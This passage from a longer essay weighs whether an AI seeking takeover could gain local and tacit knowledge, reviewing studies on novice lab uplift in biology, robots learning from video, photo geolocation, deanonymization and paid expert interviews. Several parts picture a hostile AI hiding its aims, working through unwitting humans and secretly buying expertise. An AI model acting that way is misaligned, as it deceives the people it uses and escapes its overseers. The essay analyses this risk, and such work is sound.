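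The Spaniards also still needed people to grow food and mine silver, so they had a reason to keep the populations they defeated alive. An AI that had automated that work would not need them. Anyone who understood this would have good reason to refuse to help the AI, but it could hide its aims or work through humans who did not reveal what they were working for.

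## Do models trained on text and video acquire practical skill?

Cortés had to learn about Mexico from the people he met there. An AI model is trained on much of what people have written and filmed, and if it could learn practical skill from that material, it would rely less on informants.

A model may be good at answering questions about a skilled job but unable to guide a novice through it, or good at guiding novices but unable to do the job itself through a robot. An AI that ruled through unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces, as in Cotra and Lee's debate, would have to guide them well, while an AI that did without people would need machines that could do the work. Many of the most careful measurements of these abilities come from biology laboratories, because governments and AI companies fear that models could help amateurs make dangerous viruses.

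### Answering questions about skilled work

In early 2025 models began to beat experts at questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting experiments, a skill virologists usually learn in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialities.

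In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then tested whether novices could use this ability. They gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience hard biology problems to solve on a computer, sometimes with several mid-2025 models and sometimes with only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a three- to fourfold increase. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

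Experts had also taken four of the tests, and novices with models beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, while experts scored 22 per cent. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. Novices also tended to do better when they deferred to the models. So they had probably not learned much biology and were mostly passing on the models' answers.

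Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge. But every task in their study took place on a screen, and they acknowledge that nobody knows yet how well the gains would transfer to a laboratory. One reason for doubt is a 2025 test in which AI agents had to design, run and analyse experiments with an atomic-force microscope. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do well in the laboratory.

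Models also have trouble with questions whose answers depend on the place. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on urban planning and found that they were better at broad analysis than at recalling facts. Deng and colleagues explain that planning facts vary between jurisdictions and change over time, so general patterns are a poor guide to them. They conclude that planners have a practical wisdom that resists computation. However, planning rules are mostly published, and a human planner who moved to a new city would have to look them up too. Much of the local knowledge the models lacked was therefore not tacit, and access to the city's rules might remedy much of the weakness.

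### Guiding novices through laboratory work

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial so far of whether models can guide people through laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

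Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and the general use of AI models. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Active Site also published the success rate for each task, including a warm-up and an extension:

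| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The result surprised many experts. In a forecasting study alongside the trial, specialists and forecasters with accurate track records had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with models and 12 per cent of those without would complete the core tasks.

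Hong and colleagues calculate that so few people finished that, if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. After the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (models made success less likely) to 2.62. They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models probably gave people modest help, much of it in getting started and making progress.

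The results for individual tasks don't fit the idea that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Keeping human cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. The researchers had expected novices to find this hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model. The model group did even better, and succeeded about six days sooner. Models helped least with assembling DNA, even though much of the difficulty there is choosing the right pieces by reading their sequences, the sort of explicit information that computers handle well.

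Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text can. If so, people can learn some tacit skills from a recording, provided they can practise afterwards. The physicists who failed to build the laser Collins studied from written sources had no such recordings. But this is evidence about how people learn from video, and they already have years of experience using their hands.

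*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which models appeared to help more. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in the model group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what novices can do with only a model.

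While preparing the Los Alamos trial, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Its instructions reflected what laboratory machines tend to look like rather than the machine in front of the volunteers. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, though its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

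Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports stronger effects from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a plan is closer to answering questions than to laboratory skill. The laboratory result is harder to interpret without a comparison group, since some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without a model.

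### Was the problem missing skill or bad advice?

If Active Site's novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice from the models was also to blame. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went through the laboratory notebooks and chat logs of people in the model group.

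The original analysis of the DNA task counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the lab work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces of DNA, and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The higher figure is probably too generous, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, a large share of the failures began with a choice that takes no manual skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about that choice.

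Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find a bigger improvement over people without models. That seems likely, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Active Site's result therefore remains the best measurement of how well models guide novices in a laboratory, although it covers only mid-2025 models. Its findings that don't depend on the model, such as how many novices can learn to keep cells alive in eight weeks, should stay relevant for longer.

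The trial may also have understated what the models of 2025 could do. A co-author, writing for METR, points out that such a trial measures participants' ability to use a model as well as the model's own ability. In the model group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, so the models could not see what was going wrong. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. An AI directing workers could watch through a camera and interrupt as soon as it noticed a mistake, without waiting for questions. The trial did not test that arrangement, which matters most for an AI trying to rule through unskilled people.

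Such an AI would also have to decide what its workers should try next, and the models of September 2026 were still poor at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) consists of 20 tasks built from the private records of laboratories. In each task, an AI agent received everything the laboratory knew at a given moment and had to choose the next experiment. Reilly and colleagues scored the choice against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria.

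The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed. But they lacked the sense of which facts mattered that the expert who noticed the transformer in Collins's laser study had. The score may slightly understate their ability, because an experiment other than the one the laboratory chose might have been just as good.

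### Learning from transcripts of skilled workers

Models have done much better at learning judgement from recordings in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a business software company that introduced an AI assistant to read customers' messages and suggest replies. Its developers had trained it on transcripts of earlier conversations, using data on each conversation's outcome and which agents performed best.

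The agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent for the least skilled and least experienced agents. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

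Two further findings suggest that the assistant was passing on the habits of the best agents. The weaker agents' messages became more like those of the stronger ones. And when a software failure made the assistant temporarily unavailable, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they received it.

The best agents had not written down what they did differently, and some probably could not have. The model found the patterns by comparing many conversations and their outcomes. This is good evidence that an AI can codify people's know-how without asking them to explain it. But support by text chat is unusually easy to learn this way, because the transcript contains everything the agent and the customer wrote to each other, and the company can tell whether the problem was solved. A film of a welder doesn't record the pressure of the hand or the heat of the metal, and it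 may be months before anyone finds out whether the weld was good.

### Robots that learn from video and practice

Robots are the most direct test of whether a model can learn manual skill from recordings. One difficulty is that a film doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to repeat what it shows. To address this, researchers at Meta first trained a model called V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video, so that it learned to predict how scenes develop. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, so that it learned how an arm's movements change the scene.

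The model could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the object. Since 62 hours is very little practice, much of what the model knew about moving objects must have come from ordinary video. But moving a cup from one place to another is simple enough for small children and takes far less skill than a trade.

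Harder jobs have taken more practice. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a model that learned first from human demonstrations and then by practising on real robots while people corrected its mistakes. It could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, practice with corrections more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed and roughly halved their failures. Demonstrations were therefore enough to get the robots started, but the robots became reliable only after trying the work themselves. Both sets of results are from 2025, so they are a lower bound on what robots can learn from recordings, and current robots may well do better.

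Robots in scientific laboratories also learn from experience, but within narrower limits. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system that records what happens in its experiments and uses those lessons later without retraining the underlying model. It can only combine skills that people have designed for it, which its developers say may limit how well it handles unfamiliar operations and new kinds of failure. An earlier automated laboratory, A-Lab, made inorganic materials using recipes that software had extracted from scientific papers. In January 2026 its creators corrected their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that robots, instruments and written knowledge can work together, but does not treat its reported number of discoveries as reliable.

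### What recordings leave out

Models have learned the most from recordings that capture what skilled people do and what worked, even if nobody has described the skill. Customer support provides such recordings. It may even be a counterexample to Collins's view that a group's shared standards are the one kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit. Those standards include what counts as a polite or reassuring reply, and the assistant evidently picked up at least some of them. Collins could answer that the model was only copying past judgements, and that people would have to supply new examples whenever the standards changed.

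Bodily skill can be learned partly from films. Active Site's novices and Meta's robot arms learned a good deal this way, but in both cases someone also needed equipment to practise on. The need for practice would delay an AI less than it delays people, because once one robot has learned a movement, what it learned can be copied to other robots of the same design.

The skills that models have not yet learned well from recordings are mostly the ones that take people longest to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire. The times are estimates based on the contributing SecureBio scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. People learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. They take weeks to months to learn to recognise common problems, months to years to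 learn to adapt a procedure to local equipment and conditions, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes.

Jia and colleagues argue that critics exaggerate the barrier by lumping all these skills together, since someone who wants to do harm may need only the basic ones. Active Site's results support this argument for the basic skills, because about four-fifths of its novices learned to handle tiny volumes of liquid accurately. But an AI that had to keep a chip factory running would need the skills that take longest to learn. The Taiwanese technicians Lee worries about have spent years adapting to local conditions.

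Public records are a poor source for those skills. Scientists mostly publish experiments that worked, with their clearest images. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, OpenAI warns that such images may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict. If an AI could get recordings from inside workplaces, they would contain many more failures. But a fault that has occurred only twice in one factory would still leave very little to learn from. The technicians who fixed it had no more examples, but they could open the machine and try things until it worked.

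## Can superior intelligence work out local conditions from little data?

An AI that cannot open a faulty machine might still be intelligent enough to infer the cause of the fault from very little evidence. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for such inference in his May 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The story takes place in a world where geniuses are common. Stars all over the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that forms a picture, and another picture follows every ten years. People work out the physics of the senders' universe from a handful of these pictures. Much later, they work out the senders' psychology and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans represent an AI that thinks far faster than its makers.

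Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". Ball retells this as a claim that the AI could infer relativity, which is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made.

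titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that the frames would not even support Newton's theory. They might show that the apple is a solid object falling at a steady acceleration. But Newton's theory is that masses attract one another, and two apples side by side do not visibly do so. If they floated half a metre apart in perfectly still air, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and the slightest draught would hide the movement. Simpler explanations fit the frames just as well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. The frames might also be an animation. titotal had asked readers to study a picture of an apple and another of some grass, then revealed that both came from graphics software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

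Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's actual wording, because he said only that the AI would consider relativity. But a list of hypotheses that includes the right one is of little use until measurements show which to keep. No real AI would be so short of data, as titotal concedes, and it could look relativity up. For a takeover, it matters more whether an AI could use limited data to infer facts it can't look up, such as which machines in a plant are about to fail.

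### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball thinks superior intelligence often can't work out local conditions from little data. In his example of the dry planet, the AI has a map of the mountains and must predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be after fifty years of rain. Ball thinks the AI could only wait, because of what the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, which means that no calculation reaches the exact result sooner than the process itself.

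Ball gives no proof that rivers have this property, and a computer can simulate fifty years of rain in less than fifty years. The simulation would probably go wrong because the map leaves out details such as the hardness of the rock and the path of each storm, and small errors in these can put the simulated river on a different slope. So Ball is probably right about the exact positions, but largely because the AI lacks data. The rough answer that he rules out would also be useful. Water runs downhill, so anyone deciding where to put a bridge or a dam would learn a lot from a map of the valleys.

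### What no reasoning can recover

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from data. He wrote in the same story that each new bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that no one can learn about something from data unconnected to it. He argued that this limit is far above anything humans achieve.

Suppose an AI needs to know which of a port's ten cranes are working this morning. Each crane has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, and nothing the AI has observed is evidence about any of them. Even a superintelligence would have only a (½)¹⁰, or 1/1024, chance of guessing all ten correctly, the same as someone tossing a coin for each crane.

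The condition of real cranes, however, is related to recorded facts such as their age, the maker's fault reports, orders for spare parts and how long ships have been waiting. If the AI could use these to predict each crane's condition with 95 per cent reliability, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Its uncertainty would fall from ten bits to about three. It would have got the other seven bits from a good model of how ports and cranes generally behave, without anybody looking at the cranes.

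This helps less with plans that need many facts to be right at once. With 100 cranes and the same reliability, the AI would make five mistakes on average. A plan that works with any 90 of the cranes would probably still succeed, but the chance of being right about all 100 is below 1 per cent, so a plan that needs every crane would almost certainly fail. The mistakes may also be correlated. If the AI has misunderstood how this port maintains its equipment, it could be wrong about most of the cranes.

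The 95 per cent is only an assumption. Researchers have used photographs and anonymous writing to test how much a good model can infer about a particular place or person.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander asked OpenAI's o3 model to work out where some old photographs were taken, none of which he had ever put online, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. It correctly placed a picture of bare rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal, but failed on a student's room in California and a close-up of a lawn in Michigan. It also failed on a photograph of the whole house, which it put in a suburb of Minneapolis. Alexander looked up that suburb and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. The photograph of the house had plenty of detail, but many American suburbs share those details.

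Models are much better than ordinary people at working out where a photograph was taken. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California of the kind that people post on social media. They tested 13 models and 268 people with little or no experience of the task. The people's median error was 37 kilometres and GPT-5's was about 4, although GPT-5 gave a usable answer for only 78 per cent of the photographs. Counting its failures to answer as misses, GPT-5 came within 564 metres 17 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the people.

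Experts are harder to beat. GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess where a Street View image comes from. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to missing by about 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to about 70 kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the players had a map but only a minute per round, and counting only the better guess raises their average. The test did not include the newest models. Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646 when it could not move along the street, so it could infer nearly everything it needed from the spot where it started.

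The models were much less reliable on more local questions. The five models that were best at naming places identified 22 to 24 of 27 countries, but only 3 to 5 of 11 streets. A model can often identify a country from road markings, plants and buildings because it has seen similar ones in many other pictures, but it usually has to find the street sign to name a street.

### Working out who wrote something

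Models can also infer facts about people from what they write. *IP-Dialog* (2025) tested this with artificial conversations, and human annotators scored 68.8 per cent while GPT-4o scored 81.8. Newer models can often name the writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous scientific peer reviews that had never been public. It named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time from a single review, without web access or a list of candidates. It also named the account behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. Desai and colleagues did not test people, but they would probably score far lower.

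The model could do this because its training data included a lot of writing by the same people. It named the reviewer in 76 per cent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and in none by people it rated as unknown. Desai and colleagues also varied how long it reasoned about Reddit comments. Extra reasoning helped most with accounts that were slightly familiar, raising accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent. Accuracy rose only from zero to 8 per cent for unfamiliar accounts, and stayed at about 90 per cent for very familiar ones.

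An AI that can search the web can look for the missing information itself. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the profiles of 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News, removed their names and links, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It identified 67 per cent of them, and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. These people had originally linked to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could do the same work in hours, so the main gain is in cost, which was $1 to $4 per person.

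They also tried to match people's posts in one film forum with the same people's posts in other film forums. They matched only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Models have done worse at judging character. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reports that partners and human raters judged personality better than GPT-4 did in a study of 155 Czech participants. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found that models' judgements from real interviews agreed poorly with standard psychological tests. Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But which side a colonel would take matters more to an AI planning a coup than where he lives, and there is much weaker evidence that models can infer people's loyalties.

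### Laws and particulars

A law can be easier to infer from sparse data than a particular fact, because a law holds everywhere and so an observation made anywhere is evidence about it. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead balls in one building, and his result applies throughout the universe. He still needed a heavy apparatus built for the purpose and a case to keep out the wind, which is titotal's main point against the webcam example. But Cavendish could not have learned from that experiment which roofs in the next street were leaking. Finding that out requires observing the roofs or something that depends on them.

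Superior intelligence could replace some of what people now learn only from an expert, because some tacit knowledge is about laws of nature. The builders of Collins's laser did not realise that the inductance of a transformer mattered, but a much better physicist might have worked it out from electrical theory without visiting anyone. Intelligence would help less with finding Hayek's idle machines. Their owners could describe them in a sentence, but which ones are idle depends on this week's orders and breakdowns.

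Many useful local facts can be only partly inferred from general knowledge. Ports have enough in common that an AI that had read about hundreds of them could probably guess which office issues permits in one it had never seen. It would be less likely to guess which clerk there actually decides, and it could not know the clerk's name without finding some trace of him. To learn what it could not infer, the AI would need fresh measurements or somebody to ask.

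### Facts that someone is hiding or faking

Inference also depends on the evidence being honest. Suppose an AI thinks a warehouse is as likely to have guards as not, and then reads a report that it has none. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the report is true are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(report | no guards) / P(report | guards).

If the owner would publish the same report whether or not the guards are there, the AI learns nothing about the guards from reading it. Careful reasoning would keep the AI from being fooled by the report, but the AI still would not know whether the guards are there.

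A good reasoner is hard to deceive, though, because a fake has to agree with everything else the reasoner can see. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player who narrowly lost to o3 over five rounds, planted false GPS data in his photographs. Willison (2025) reports that o3 noticed that coordinates in suburban Bangkok didn't fit a picture of a coffee-growing region in the Andes.

Most people also don't know which details reveal personal information about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer something personal, such as the writer's age or income. The participants did little better than chance at predicting what it could infer. When told what it could infer, they rewrote the text to hide it, but succeeded only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing, their most common method, was the least effective. Luo and colleagues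 found that blurring the obvious clues in a photograph gave only partial protection, because other clues remained.

People who hide things can also use AI. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the inference more often than the participants' did, and *Not Where You Think* (2026) proposes altering photographs before their release to make them harder for models to locate. Models may also be slow to correct a wrong first guess. *GeoAgent* (2026) found that when a model's final guess about a location was wrong, looking around had hardly brought it any closer, apparently because it kept to its first guess. A planted clue might work well against such a system if the system found it early.

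Choosing a fact at random is the surest way to prevent a superior reasoner from working it out. If a guard rolls dice to decide when to patrol, or software generates a long random password, the AI cannot infer the result from what it already knows. It would have to watch the guard, steal the password or trick someone into revealing it.

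## Can an AI get the knowledge by asking people?

An AI that cannot infer which clerk decides on a port's permits could call the port and ask. It could learn many of the facts Hayek had in mind with only a question or two, if it knew whom to call and the person was willing to answer. Skills are harder to learn this way, because skilled people leave out much of what they do when they describe it.

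To learn by asking people, an AI would have to find those with the relevant knowledge, get them to talk, put their answers into a usable form, and check the result. Engineers first tried to do this systematically when they built expert systems, which were programs that applied a specialist's rules.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It used several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has these signs, then this organism is likely". To write the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, ran the program on real cases and showed the specialist its mistakes, which often reminded the specialist of an exception. The work was slow, and each new rule made the whole set harder to keep consistent.

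Some expert systems worked well, but they never became widespread. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of capturing what experts know, which researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Companies mostly chose databases, which are tables of facts and much easier to build.

Language models have removed one difficulty in getting knowledge from experts. *BC Protocol* (2026), a proposal for collecting experts' reasoning as training data, points out that older interview methods had to produce formal rules, whereas a model can learn from reasoning in ordinary language. Nobody has to translate experts' explanations into formal rules any more, but experts still have to notice what they do before they can explain it.

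### What experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods designed to help experts notice their tacit knowledge. The interviewer walks an expert through a job step by step, asking what they look for, what choices they face and what tends to go wrong.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much experts omit without such help. Three surgeons taught an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps, drawn up with the help of three others. On average, the surgeons who taught left out 73 per cent of the decisions, 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge and 51 per cent of the actions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. In later interviews, they described 44 per cent of all the steps unprompted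 and 66 per cent with prompting.

Three surgeons and five decisions are too few for a precise figure, but similar results exist for other procedures. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* found that the method produced an account of inserting a shunt into an artery that was about 70 per cent more complete than surgeons' unaided recall. Surgeons may also omit more than the study could detect, since its list contained only steps that some surgeon had put into words.

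Asking more people helps if they omit different steps. If each surgeon independently described 66 per cent of the steps, three of them would together cover about 96 per cent (1 − 0.34³). But experts probably tend to omit the same steps, the ones that practice has made automatic, and more interviews would not reveal steps that no expert notices taking.

Human interviewers also need a lot of time. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months for the analysis of one operation, typically with more than 15 experts. An AI could interview all of them on the same day if they were all available.

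### Examples instead of explanations

An AI can also ask experts to show what they would do, then work out the reasons itself. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their account of how to respond to a child's mistake into three steps. The team had also collected hundreds of short exchanges, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these exchanges to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to work out the steps in the experts' thinking.

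They then gave different guidance to 456 people who had never tutored mathematics, and compared their replies with the experts' on a ten-point scale:

| Guidance for the novices | How far they fell short of the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the exchanges | 0.48 points |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 points |
| Steps GPT-4o extracted from the exchanges | −0.09 points (slightly better than the experts) |

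Before it had seen any exchanges, the model could already say about as much as the experts could, presumably because teachers have written a great deal about correcting mistakes. The exchanges gave it something that neither the experts' account nor its training had supplied, which Cho and colleagues found was mostly about how to word a reply.

Like the findings from customer support, this result may not carry over to manual trades. But it suggests that experts who can't explain what they do may need to answer only a few hundred sample cases.

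### The market in expertise

AI companies already buy this kind of help on a large scale. Models can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can test whether software runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write the tests. A typical worker invents a request that a user might make, writes an ideal answer, and lists in detail what makes it ideal. The list serves much the same purpose as a cognitive task analysis, and companies can then train a model against it.

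Mercor, one of the largest firms in this market, raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to check an AI's portfolios and retirement plans, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour.

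A well-funded buyer could easily afford these rates, even though they are high pay for the worker. At $150 an hour, ten hours with each of 100,000 people would cost $150 million, a fifth of what Mercor has just raised.

So far the buyers have mostly wanted knowledge of desk work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 tests of AI systems and found that they covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tests reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. This coverage is a rough guide to what companies have bought, since tests are not training data. But knowledge can go unbought even when people could put it into words, and an AI that needed knowledge of mines or power stations could pay for it.

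People who sell their expertise often don't know who is buying it. The Chinese feature describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, whom an AI called Melvin interviewed for a job at Mercor. She agreed to have monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training or why. A hostile AI could probably buy expertise the same way without revealing itself. Its purchases would not be entirely private, though, because intermediary firms can lose control of the information they hold. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor had already lost its business with Meta because of a security breach.

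### Interviewing thousands of people at once

Until recently, anyone who wanted to hear from thousands of people had to use a questionnaire, because interviewers cost too much. Anthropic (2025) removed that limit with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that writes questions, adapts them during the conversation and helps researchers analyse the answers. In its first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a second round, in which 80,508 people took part within a week, across 159 countries and 70 languages. One human interviewer working 40 hours a week would have needed nearly ten years to conduct that many 15-minute interviews.

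Both rounds were about people's use of AI, their hopes and their fears. Nobody has published a study in which an AI interviewed thousands of workers about how to do their jobs, and 15 minutes would be far too short for such an interview.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a trained person or an AI model. The model asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65 per cent more text. The answers seemed about equally specific, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial difference. On the first day the model kept repeating itself, so the researchers discarded those interviews and fixed the model. It was tiny by current standards, so its faults are weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

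In an interview with Claude for Anthropic, a microbiologist described a strain of bacteria that needed attention when the cells reached particular colours. The microbiologist said that the differences "have to be seen to be understood" and that instructions are "seldom written down anywhere". Claude learned from the interview that the colours matter, which an outsider might never have guessed, but an AI would need photographs or a camera at the bench to learn what they look like.

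Recording the answers can introduce errors too. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI's summary may leave out or alter details, so researchers should check it. Informants can also be wrong without lying, like the laser builders who told Collins's British scientists that electrodes needed very exact machining. Comparing several people's answers would catch some mistakes and lies. The best way to check instructions is to have someone who has never done the job try them, which takes equipment and time.

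### What people tell chatbots without being asked

More than a billion people use chatbots, and many describe their work to get help with it. A technician who asks why a pump keeps failing has to say which pump it is, what the crew has tried and what happened. If he later reports that the third suggestion worked, he has supplied a small piece of local knowledge that may not be written down anywhere else.

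Employers have had trouble preventing this. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* cites a 2026 survey in which 48 per cent of employees admitted to uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots. It also reports that Samsung restricted ChatGPT after staff in its chip division pasted source code and internal meeting notes into it within three weeks of getting access.

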